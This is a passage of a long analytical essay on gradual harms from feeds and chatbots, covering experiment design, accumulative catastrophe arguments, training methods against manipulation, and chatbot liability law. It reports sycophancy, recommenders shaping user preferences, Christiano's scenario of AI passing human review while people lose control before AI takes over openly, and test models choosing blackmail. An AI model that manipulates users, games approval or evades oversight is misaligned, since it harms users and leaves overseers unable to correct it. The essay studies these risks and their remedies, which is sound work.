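Now suppose researchers randomly assign half of all users to each kind of feed. About half of everyone's friends then have engagement ranking, and their having it adds 3 points to the average in both groups. The groups average 55 and 53, so the trial finds an effect of 2 points, a quarter of the full 8. Adding participants makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 8.

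Assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed helps. If nine tenths of a person's friends are in their group, and the rest are split evenly between the two feeds, the averages become 57.7 and 50.3, so the trial measures 7.4 of the 8 points.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. If a new feed promotes its users' own posts, they will gain likes at other people's expense, and the gain will disappear once everyone has the feed.

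People can affect each other through the ranking even if they never meet. D'Ignazi and colleagues built a news site where each visitor's clicks changed the order of articles for later visitors. In the strongest version of their model, clicking on an article adds 1 point to its popularity, and clicking and then highlighting it adds 101. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so their choices rose to the top, where more moderate people on the same side also clicked on them. In the experiment, which involved hundreds of people, a ranking that rewarded highlighting and was personalised by political side led to more extreme and polarised reading than a neutral one. The team did not measure whether opinions changed.

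Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the sleep experiment. The system learns from all its users together, so the treated group's reactions may have changed the control group's feeds as well, which would make the measured effect too small. Stray and colleagues also expect their rankers to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and creators would adapt. The prediction is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

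Outside researchers can rarely run the necessary trials. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms experiment constantly but disclose little, and that their collaborations with researchers, such as Meta's, are rare and selective. It proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run feeds for real users without the company's permission.

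### Two readings of the null results

There is a serious case against the criticism of engagement ranking. The Meta studies tried several changes that substantially altered people's feeds, but their attitudes did not change substantially. The X experiment, run without the company's involvement, also found precise null effects on partisanship and affective polarisation, even for people new to the algorithm. Neither that experiment nor the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues found any effect on well-being. Affective polarisation in the United States has also been rising for four decades, so much of the increase happened before ranked feeds existed. If feeds were a major cause of polarisation, some of these experiments should have found effects larger than a degree or two.

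The opposing argument is that the trials were too short and changed only one person's feed at a time. If engagement ranking caused the entire increase of 0.6 degrees a year at a steady rate, it would add 0.08 degrees in seven weeks. If people's thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, detecting this by comparing averages would take more than two million people per group. Both groups would also keep reading posts by people whose feeds had not changed. Removing the algorithm does not undo the habits people formed while using it. X users, for example, kept following the activists they had found. Leaving the platform altogether may do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

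The result of a short trial can also depend on when it is run. In simulations reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months studied, although it usually reduces it.

The null results are good evidence against a large effect of a person's own feed on their polarisation within weeks or months, but weak evidence about the effect of a whole society using such feeds for ten years. That does not make a long-term effect likely, and the claim that there is one deserves less confidence because no feasible trial could contradict it. For anger and polarisation, the experiments support at most a small effect that depends on which posts a feed promotes. They do not count against Russell's claim, because none of them measured whether people became more predictable.

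### What carries over to chatbots

The sleep experiment applies most directly to chatbots. A chatbot that tells a lonely user to go to bed may get a warm reply and a thumbs-up. If its developer trains on such ratings, the next version may offer more of whatever the user enjoyed about the message, and conversations may get longer. To check whether this keeps people up later, the developer would have to measure how late they stay up before and after the new training.

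The asymmetry on X probably also carries over to chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model in 2025, users stopped receiving its flattery, but the withdrawal could not repair any friendship a user had ended on its advice. A trial that takes a chatbot away from experienced users may therefore miss changes that began when they first used it.

Small effects from feeds are no reason to expect small effects from chatbots. A feed can only choose from what people have posted, while a chatbot can write an argument for one reader and answer each objection. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, opinions moved by 12.9 points out of 100 immediately after conversations with AI, though the AI had instructions to persuade.

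Interference also takes a different form with chatbots. Most conversations are private, so one user's answers do not appear on another user's screen, and a trial that randomises individuals should measure effects on them more cleanly. It would still miss any effect on the woman's brother unless researchers also questioned him.

Russell's incentive could apply to chatbots, since a user whose approval is easy to predict is easier to please. It would be stronger if developers rewarded chatbots for continued use over several months instead of for single answers.

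## How small, unrecorded harms could add up to a catastrophe

Most of the effects researchers have found of feeds and chatbots are small for the average person. Some writers on AI safety argue that such effects could still add up to a disaster for a whole society. This *accumulative risk* builds up through many uses of AI that are each acceptable on their own, rather than through one decisive event.

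### A million extra cases

Suppose a billion people use an assistant, and without it 2% of them would become depressed in a given year. If the assistant raises that rate to 2.1%, a million more people become depressed each year.

A trial would probably miss this. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers could expect 210 cases among users and 200 among non-users. Chance alone often makes two such groups differ by 20 or more cases, so the trial would have only about an 8% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need about 315,000 people in each group.

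Depression caused by an assistant would be hard to detect because depression is already common. If a harm never occurred without the assistant, ten cases would stand out. National statistics are little help with common harms, because rates of depression change for many reasons, and once nearly everyone uses an assistant, there are few non-users left for comparison.

A large harm can therefore go undetected, but this isn't evidence that one exists. If an assistant prevented a million cases a year, that benefit would be just as hard to detect.

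### From many harms to one catastrophe

A million extra cases of depression would cause a great deal of suffering, but they would not be a catastrophe for civilisation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "existential" for outcomes in which humanity dies out or its potential to thrive declines beyond recovery. After a million extra cases, hospitals, courts and elections would still work, and people could still find the fault and fix it. Doubling the number of cases would double the suffering without making the fault harder to fix.

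To get from small harms to a catastrophe, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI has small effects on a very large number of people.
2. These effects push in a common direction.
3. They persist or reinforce one another.
4. The institutions that would correct them depend on the people affected.
5. The damage becomes hard to reverse.

The first three can produce a very large total harm. The fourth is needed to turn that harm into a catastrophe, because with it the damage also weakens the means of repair.

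A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Each year AI adds some damage to society, and institutions repair a share of the existing damage. In one version, they always repair 20%. In the other, the share starts at 20% and falls by one percentage point for every point of damage, until it reaches zero.

| New damage per year | If repair stays at 20% | If damage weakens repair |
|---|---|---|
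| 0.9 points | Settles at 4.5 | Settles at about 6.8 |
| 1.1 points | Settles at 5.5 | Never settles |

If repair is constant, a little more damage each year makes the total level off slightly higher, but if damage weakens repair, the same increase means it never levels off. The danger is easy to overlook because, with 1.1 points of damage a year, the total takes about 36 years to rise from 8 to 12 and seems to have almost levelled off. It then rises faster and faster until repair stops.

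The evidence for the five premises is uneven:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Small effects on many people | Trials support this for some outcomes, such as satisfaction with other people, but not for others, such as loneliness. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare in conversations with Claude. |
| A common direction | Mixed. Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which pushes people who disagree in opposite directions. |
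| Persistence or reinforcement | Mixed. Most persuasion fades within months, but some habits last. Trials that change one person's feed can miss reinforcement between people. |
| Institutions weaken too | Conjecture, supported by historical analogies |
| Hard to reverse | Conjecture |

### Optimising what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect a common direction. He contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them work out whether they should. A campaign can learn to persuade by trial and error because it soon finds out which messages work, but it can't learn to help this way because no quick measurement shows whether the vote will bring about the kind of society the person wants.

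It is also easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well. Machine learning widens the gap between achieving measurable goals and achieving the real ones, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for whatever goal people can measure. Christiano expects human reasoning about the future to gradually lose influence to systems that pursue measurable goals, which he calls a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

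A thumbs-up is an easily measured goal of this kind. Optimising such measures also makes correction harder. For example, a police force that gets very good at lowering reported crime also improves the figure that would have revealed its failures.

Christiano was describing what would happen if alignment failed, but in the discussion below the essay he says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In his scenario, developers train AI to act in ways that people would rate as acceptable on video, and the videos still look fine after people have lost the ability to steer society. He thinks this quiet phase could be short, perhaps around a year, before AI systems take control openly.

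### Weaker resilience and a trigger

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

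The model above can produce this pattern. When damage weakens repair and AI adds 0.9 points a year, the total settles at 6.8, but a shock that pushes it above about 13.2 makes it rise indefinitely. With constant repair, society recovers from any shock.

Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents, and financial markets collapse. Years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

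One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but societies kept functioning and economies recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to build dynamic models of these processes and validate them with historical data and experiments.

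### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how institutions could stop correcting harm. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought.

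A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and can act more independently of them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the same could become true of every government. Competition would encourage this shift, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not.

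Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This safeguard weakens if AI systems can spread ideas without human believers. Societies also develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as awareness of spam and social media addiction. These take time to form, and AI may create new hazards faster than people learn to resist them.

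People also cannot count on one institution to restrain another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the state taxes AI and uses the proceeds to support everyone, people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them for revenue.

In this account, every AI system may do exactly what its operator asked, so tests of individual systems could miss the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. Much of the remedy it proposes is downstream, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

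In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave reasons to expect that people couldn't take their work back after delegating it to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop them.

Gradual disempowerment would link many harms to a catastrophe, but its main cause would be people's loss of bargaining power. It could happen even if every conversation with a chatbot left the user better off. Harms to people's beliefs and relationships matter less here, and they matter mainly because they could make it harder for people to organise and resist.

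### Harms that safety work overlooks

Li, Jiang and Liu proposed the *trajectory neglect* thesis in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026). It holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. For example, someone might repeatedly ask an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each answer could be sympathetic and plausible, but together they could make it harder for that person to consider other explanations for the disagreement.

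The thesis gives three reasons why such harms attract little attention. They are harder to notice, because a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no evidence as clear as a dangerous answer that someone can copy and inspect. They are harder to attribute, because loneliness, for example, can be a cause of chatbot use as well as a result. They are also harder to measure, because a test of single outputs has a clear target and repeatable scoring, while researchers studying changes in people have to decide what to measure and for how long.

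Li and colleagues also describe how different harms might reinforce one another. Agreeable answers encourage a user to return and reveal more, and the system could then use those details to manipulate the user. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, because no study has established the whole loop.

They do not claim that repeated use is generally harmful, or that accumulative harms are as severe as existential ones. Their thesis explains why the first three premises remain poorly tested, but it gives no independent reason to believe that institutions will fail or that the damage will be permanent.

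### Would people notice in time?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has objected that new technologies usually do much more good than harm. Search engines, for example, optimise for things that are easy to measure, yet they have greatly improved people's access to information. AI could similarly help people to coordinate, do research and govern themselves. Ngo was thinking of narrow systems trained on simple measures, and he no longer fully endorses the objection because Christiano had more general systems in mind. Christiano answers that people could benefit enormously from AI and still lose influence relative to it.

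Ngo also suggested that the effects of systems pursuing many different goals would mostly cancel out. A million equal pushes in random directions move something only about as far as a thousand pushes in the same direction. But if one model talks to a million people, its habits are the same in every conversation, so their effects need not cancel. Even when effects cancel on average, they can still do harm. A sycophantic assistant can leave average opinion unchanged while driving opposing users further apart. If users on both sides also become less willing to admit fault, those changes add up.

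A stronger objection is that societies correct their mistakes. Ngo expects people to stop using a technology in ways that harm humanity, and to try harder the worse the harm is. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that makes risks worse but none that holds them back. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and creative workers have recently gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely and might let researchers compare regions.

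The complaint is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could let a state predict and suppress protests. But neither work shows that these effects would outweigh organised resistance.

Correction works only for harms that people notice and attribute to the right cause. The textile workers knew which machines threatened their living. In the depression example, a doctor who would have seen 20 patients now sees 21, and no one can tell which patient is the extra one. People can also blame the wrong thing. Jedlička points out that the political response to layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames.

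Attempts to correct a problem can hide it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares RLHF to a pay scheme that rewards software managers for fewer error messages. The managers fix some faults and stop others from being reported, and customers probably end up worse off as undetected faults accumulate. The net effect of training on approval likewise depends on how many problems it fixes and how many it hides.

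The reply about unnoticed harms has a limit, because everyone would notice a catastrophe, such as hospitals closing or elections stopping. The argument works only if people overlook the earlier harms, or blame them on something else, until their institutions are too weak to respond. This is the least supported step, and none of these works gives evidence that AI has brought any society close to that point.

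In the discussion of Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubts that a society could stay only partly in control for long. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better AI and undo manipulation by things like click-maximising feeds. In his view, people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose almost all control.

Such AI could help only if someone looked for the harm. In the depression example, a trial would need 630,000 people to detect the harm, which is less than 0.1% of the assistant's users, but the company would have to decide to ask them about depression.

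## Training methods meant to prevent these harms

Developers can use three strategies to prevent harms that ratings miss. They can measure more of what happens to people, for example by asking users about depression and using the answers in training. They can change the reward so that a system gains nothing by influencing people. Or they can have a grader judge the system's conduct by written principles. The strategies differ in whether they address influence that earns reward, side effects that don't, or both.

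### Training on long-term well-being

Denton and colleagues divide well-being into four parts: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. In each, AI can bring an immediate benefit and a later harm. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists using AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. A doctor's thumbs-up could reflect the time saved that day, but not a later loss of expertise.

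A company can measure a system's effects on users over a longer period and still not measure their well-being. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender systems moved from clicks to "long-term value", but that companies mostly judged this value by whether users kept coming back.

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to train and test at least one mode for long-term well-being and let users choose it. Companies would still use ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals, and the assistant keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but over several weeks the replies can delay an honest assessment.

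They describe three signals that could discourage this, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- A grader scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict the outcomes that matter.
- A value model reads the conversation so far and predicts how it will turn out. Each reply gains or loses reward by changing the prediction.
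- Evaluators compare whole conversations by what followed, such as regret or greater clarity. This requires someone to collect outcomes over time.

Suppose a value model predicts a conversation's score, which is 1 if the user has no regrets a month later and 0 otherwise. It predicts 0.7 at the start, 0.5 after one reassuring reply and 0.4 after a second. The two replies get the changes in prediction, −0.2 and −0.1. The user does have regrets, so the last step adds 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The total is −0.7, the real outcome minus the opening prediction.

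Every conversation that starts this way gets its real outcome minus 0.7, so even poor predictions don't change which way of answering scores best. The predictions only let the chatbot learn sooner which replies mattered. This method, potential-based shaping, still needs the real outcome. If the developer stops asking users and rewards rising predictions alone, a chatbot can earn reward by writing replies that the value model overrates.

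A value model also can't show that the replies caused the regret. Denton and colleagues note that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a model's behaviour because many other things affect people's lives.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using long-term measurements either as part of the reward or as a constraint that training must satisfy. It also suggests using psychological signs in users' messages, such as a loss of skill, as feedback. This would be cheaper than surveys, but the assistant influences what users write, so it could learn to draw out messages that merely look healthy.

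Adding an outcome to the reward can reduce side effects that the reward previously ignored, but only those that someone measures. It is less reliable when the reward itself encourages the assistant to influence people. A penalty for isolation may outweigh the reward for making the woman feel vindicated, but it doesn't remove that reward. Measuring the outcome with a survey also gives the assistant another answer to influence. Bank records and tests of unaided skill are harder to influence than answers to a question about how satisfied someone feels.

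### Who decides what is good for a user

Someone has to choose the outcomes, and people disagree about what makes a life go well. Denton and colleagues say that developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values, and how the benefits and harms fall on different people.

Anderson and colleagues would leave much of the choice to users, who could ask for a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks along, or a coach that challenges them. An assistant that disagreed would briefly explain why, using the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels would still steer people. They also accept that following users over time threatens privacy, and want companies to collect as little data as possible and only from people who agree. They reply to critics that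 companies already optimise for engagement, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits this.

Letting users choose answers the charge of paternalism well, but it weakens the protection. People who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to pick the coach. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three models, just over half preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. The woman's brother would have no say in which mode she used, which is why Anderson and colleagues also call for limits on harm to others.

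### Path-specific objectives

Developers can avoid defining well-being if they can remove a system's reason to interfere with it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this for *delicate state*, their term for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A user's political beliefs are an example. Writing a reward for them may be hard because nobody can describe the right beliefs precisely, or because it would be wrong for a company to rank them at all.

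Leaving beliefs out of the reward formula is not enough. If a feed earns reward for clicks, and opinions affect clicks, it can still gain by changing opinions. A *causal influence diagram* makes this visible. It shows the system's decisions, the things it gets reward for, and the other relevant variables, with arrows for causal influence. A simple diagram of a feed has two paths:

posts shown → clicks

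posts shown → opinions → clicks

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if being able to set that variable independently would change how much reward the system could get. Everitt and others proved earlier that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The second path here runs through opinions, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on them.

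A *path-specific objective* removes that path from the calculation. It scores an action as

score(a) = U(a, Z under ā)

where U is the total reward, a is the action, Z is the delicate state and ā is a default action. The calculation includes the other effects of a, but assumes that the delicate state develops as it would have under ā. Changing the delicate state therefore earns nothing.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) applies the same idea to a feed that suggests five posts in turn, where the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but reading it makes them so keen on pandas that they click all the rest. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a feed that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the feed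 instead calculates clicks as though the first post had left the user's interests unchanged, five panda posts average 0.66, so it shows cats.

### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing beside a river on the shorter of two routes, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
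|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and earns 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they calculate the score as though the person stayed on the path. Barging no longer opens the short way in that calculation, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

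The agent can still respond to real changes, and takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. After barging, it took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43.

In this case, the designers could have subtracted 11 points for barging. Path-specific objectives are for cases where designers can't write such a penalty because they can't say which changes to the delicate state are bad. The agent also has no incentive to pull the person out of the river. Similarly, an assistant trained with path-specific objectives would have no incentive to correct a user's false belief if the only reward for doing so came through the change in that belief.

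Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which is about why an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which is about whether control over a variable would affect the reward of the best policy. Both require a path from the decision, through the outcome, to the reward, so removing that path rules out both. An agent can still cause the outcome while pursuing something else.

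### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated feed with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to come back, and all users became more interested in whatever the feed showed them. Several neural networks chose the articles, and copies of the most successful ones regularly replaced the least successful. By default, this process favoured users with predictable tastes and made their tastes even more predictable, as Russell feared.

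The team treated users' preferences as delicate, but allowed the networks to earn loyalty through good recommendations. When calculating which networks were most successful, they replaced users' current preferences with one of three estimates:

- their preferences at the start;
- the preferences they would have developed if the feed had chosen articles at random;
- the preferences they would have if each user's favourite type became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

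All three versions reduced the change in preferences by a similar amount, though the one based on random articles did slightly better. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

The simulated users' preferences still changed. Even a feed that chose every article at random changed them somewhat, because the users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate feeds changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often. Real users may not react this way, so the experiment tests the method, not Russell's claim about people.

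### Where the method falls short

A path-specific objective removes the reward for influencing a delicate state, but it does not prevent influence as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. However, stability is a matter of degree and is hard to prove.

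The woman's opinion of her brother was probably less stable, since she discussed it in private with one assistant. Suppose 60% of users like her approve of an answer that blames the brother and 40% approve of balanced advice, and the whole difference comes from feeling vindicated. If the developer treats her opinion as delicate, both answers score 40%. But if the blaming answer is also slightly clearer, and clarity adds two percentage points, it still scores higher, and she still breaks off contact.

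Armstrong and Gorman describe a similar problem in a mobile game. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has a flashy, overpriced sword. The new player loses, concludes that the sword made the difference and buys one. The developer could reward the system for purchases calculated as though the player's opinion of the swords had not changed. But the player also learns from the match how the game works. If this knowledge and the mistaken opinion tend to change together, a system rewarded for the effects of the knowledge can still choose the same match. Researchers who had developed the idea of a control incentive agreed in a reply that a system without one may still influence a variable as a side effect. They renamed the idea "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear.

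The score is also hard to calculate. Suppose a feed leads a user to join a forum, which makes them click more but also changes their opinions. To calculate the path-specific score, developers need to know how much the user would click if they had joined the forum but their opinions had developed as though they hadn't. No experiment can create that combination. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify these effects. Developers can estimate them with extra assumptions, or calculate them in a simulator, where they can set opinions directly. The simulated result depends on how well the simulator predicts changes in opinion, which is also a weakness of simulated hindsight feedback.

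Developers would also have to draw the causal diagram, measure beliefs at least roughly, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this last step a complicated ethical decision, so the method still requires moral judgement even though it avoids ranking people's beliefs.

### A limit on how far preferences may move

*Constructive Alignment* proposes capping influence instead of removing the incentive for it. A developer compares the user's preferences with those the user would have had under a baseline policy:

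gap at time t = distance(average preferences with the system, average preferences with the baseline)

*Bounded influence* limits the gap to a fixed size at any time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period to a budget.

Suppose a user's support for a policy would have stayed at 50 out of 100. The gap between their actual support and this baseline may never exceed 5 points, and the weekly gaps may add up to at most 40. A system that moves the user to 54 and leaves them there stays within the first limit but uses up the 40-point budget in ten weeks. A system that moves them to 55 for only four weeks uses half of it. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes more than brief ones. The paper presents the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but the formula caps the distance from the baseline, so it would allow the whole 5-point change in one step.

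The calculation also has to treat each user separately, because a sycophantic assistant can push users in opposite directions without changing their average.

Bounded influence covers both influence that the reward encourages and influence that is a side effect, because the gap counts no matter why the system caused it. But it covers only changes in preferences, so it would not stop an assistant from writing a faulty payroll program. A system that gains by influencing people also still has an incentive to do so within the limits. Setting the limits to zero would remove that incentive but, like Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective, would often prevent the system from doing anything.

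The choice of baseline matters here, as it does in defining harm. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor as the baseline for education. It acknowledges that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences are part of the problem, as in addiction. Helping a gambler lose interest in betting would use up the budget just as encouraging the habit would. The paper lets developers choose the size of the limits and the measure of distance.

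### Training on written principles

Well-being objectives and bounded influence both require developers to measure people, but in the third strategy developers judge what the assistant does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. It says Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, avoid sycophancy, and not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, for example, it can provide this while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

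According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the constitution's values. Such a ranking can replace a rater's preference. In the brother's case, a grader could rank balanced advice first because it is fairer and more honest, and the woman's feeling of vindication wouldn't affect the score. This removes the reward for influencing the user, as long as the developer doesn't add user ratings to the score. A model might still learn to write answers that impress the grader.

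Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one explains the reasons behind its principles so that Claude can apply them to cases nobody anticipated. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions. Training Claude to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help might teach it to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

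In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that training examples work better when they include reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

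Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, although in these the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. Principles can therefore carry over to situations that training did not include. But anyone who reads the transcript can see that blackmail is wrong, and the tests did not measure how users fared later.

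### Recognising a harm that no one has observed

A grader can mark down conduct before it causes harm if the conduct resembles something people already know to be harmful. Askell and colleagues appeal to humanity's "accumulated wisdom" that flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive. A grader applying that wisdom could mark down the answer about the brother on the first day, five months before the woman became depressed.

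The grader would still lack information about whether the brother had been stealing from her. It may also miss a harm that builds up over many replies. If it evaluates outputs one at a time, each reply about the mixed romantic signals could pass. Developers could reduce this problem by showing the grader the whole history.

A new kind of harm is harder to prevent. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that people who talk to a chatbot for a long time can begin to see its personality traits in themselves, mostly without noticing. Before anyone had observed this, a grader reading a friendly reply would have had no reason to object. Graders can also misjudge unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the preference model from Claude's training to select good examples, and the results were even worse than the drop from 22% to 15%. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated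 for this kind of situation.

Written principles can reduce side effects that someone could foresee from the conversation, but not those that nobody has thought of. Once a study has found a new harm, developers can write a principle about it. This is safer than adding the study's survey to the reward, because training then doesn't reward the model for influencing users' answers.

### Good teaching

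A good teacher changes what pupils believe, and often what they care about, so a training method that treats all such changes as harm would rule out good teaching as well as manipulation.

Measuring outcomes works well for tutoring, because a developer can test pupils months later without the assistant. Denton and colleagues report that older tutoring software improved learning, and that generative AI can too if it gives pupils carefully designed support. Without that support, it can hold back their learning while making them feel competent. A pupil who feels competent may well give a thumbs-up, but a later test would show what they had failed to learn. The test would still not measure other aims of teaching, such as curiosity.

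A path-specific objective does not reward an AI tutor for teaching if the developer treats the pupil's beliefs as delicate. Suppose a good explanation gives a pupil a 90% chance of passing a later test, compared with 40% under the default action of saying nothing. The objective scores both at 40%. Changing the default to a human tutor whose pupils pass 80% of the time does not help, because every reply, including silence, then scores 80%. The developer could treat knowledge of physics as ordinary state and political opinions as delicate, but a history lesson about a recent war involves both knowledge and opinion.

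Bounded influence can allow teaching if the baseline is a human tutor, since a pupil's interest in physics may then grow about as much as it would with that tutor. However, the limit covers differences in either direction, so a system would also exceed it by inspiring pupils far more than the tutor would. *Constructive Alignment* adds a separate rule for beliefs, which is that factual errors that shape people's preferences must not increase on average. Good teaching usually satisfies this rule, though a teacher who starts with a simplified and partly false account might break it for a while.

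Written principles are best suited to distinguishing teaching from manipulation, because they concern how the assistant changes someone's mind. A grader can check whether an explanation is true and whether it gives the pupil reasons to examine. Askell and colleagues also distinguish a person who only wants working code from one who wants to learn to program. A full solution may suit the first person but deprive the second of practice. The grader can't tell from a clear explanation whether the pupil has learned anything, so the developer still needs to test the pupil later.

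## Legal liability when a person's own choice stands between AI and harm

If training does not prevent a harm, the injured person or their family may sue the AI company. In lawsuits over chatbots, the harm has usually come through something the user did, such as self-harm or an attack on someone else. The company can argue that the user's choice caused the harm. Courts dealt with similar arguments long before AI.

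### What a claimant must prove

Most of these suits rely on negligence, product liability or both. The cases below are all in American courts, and details of the law vary between states. A claim in negligence has five elements:

1. *Duty*: the law required the defendant to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like the claimant.
2. *Breach*: the defendant took less care than that.
3. *Cause in fact*: the harm would not have happened without the breach.
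4. *Scope of liability*, which many courts call proximate cause: the harm is one for which the law holds the defendant answerable.
5. *Damage*: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

In product liability, the claimant must show that the defendant supplied a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove causation but not carelessness.

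A chatbot may not count as a product because courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post. The post predicts that causation will decide negligence and wrongful death claims, which will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test, and the claimed breach determines what they compare the actual events with. If the breach was a careless answer, the court asks what would have happened after a careful one. If the breach was releasing the chatbot at all, the court asks what would have happened if it had not been released.

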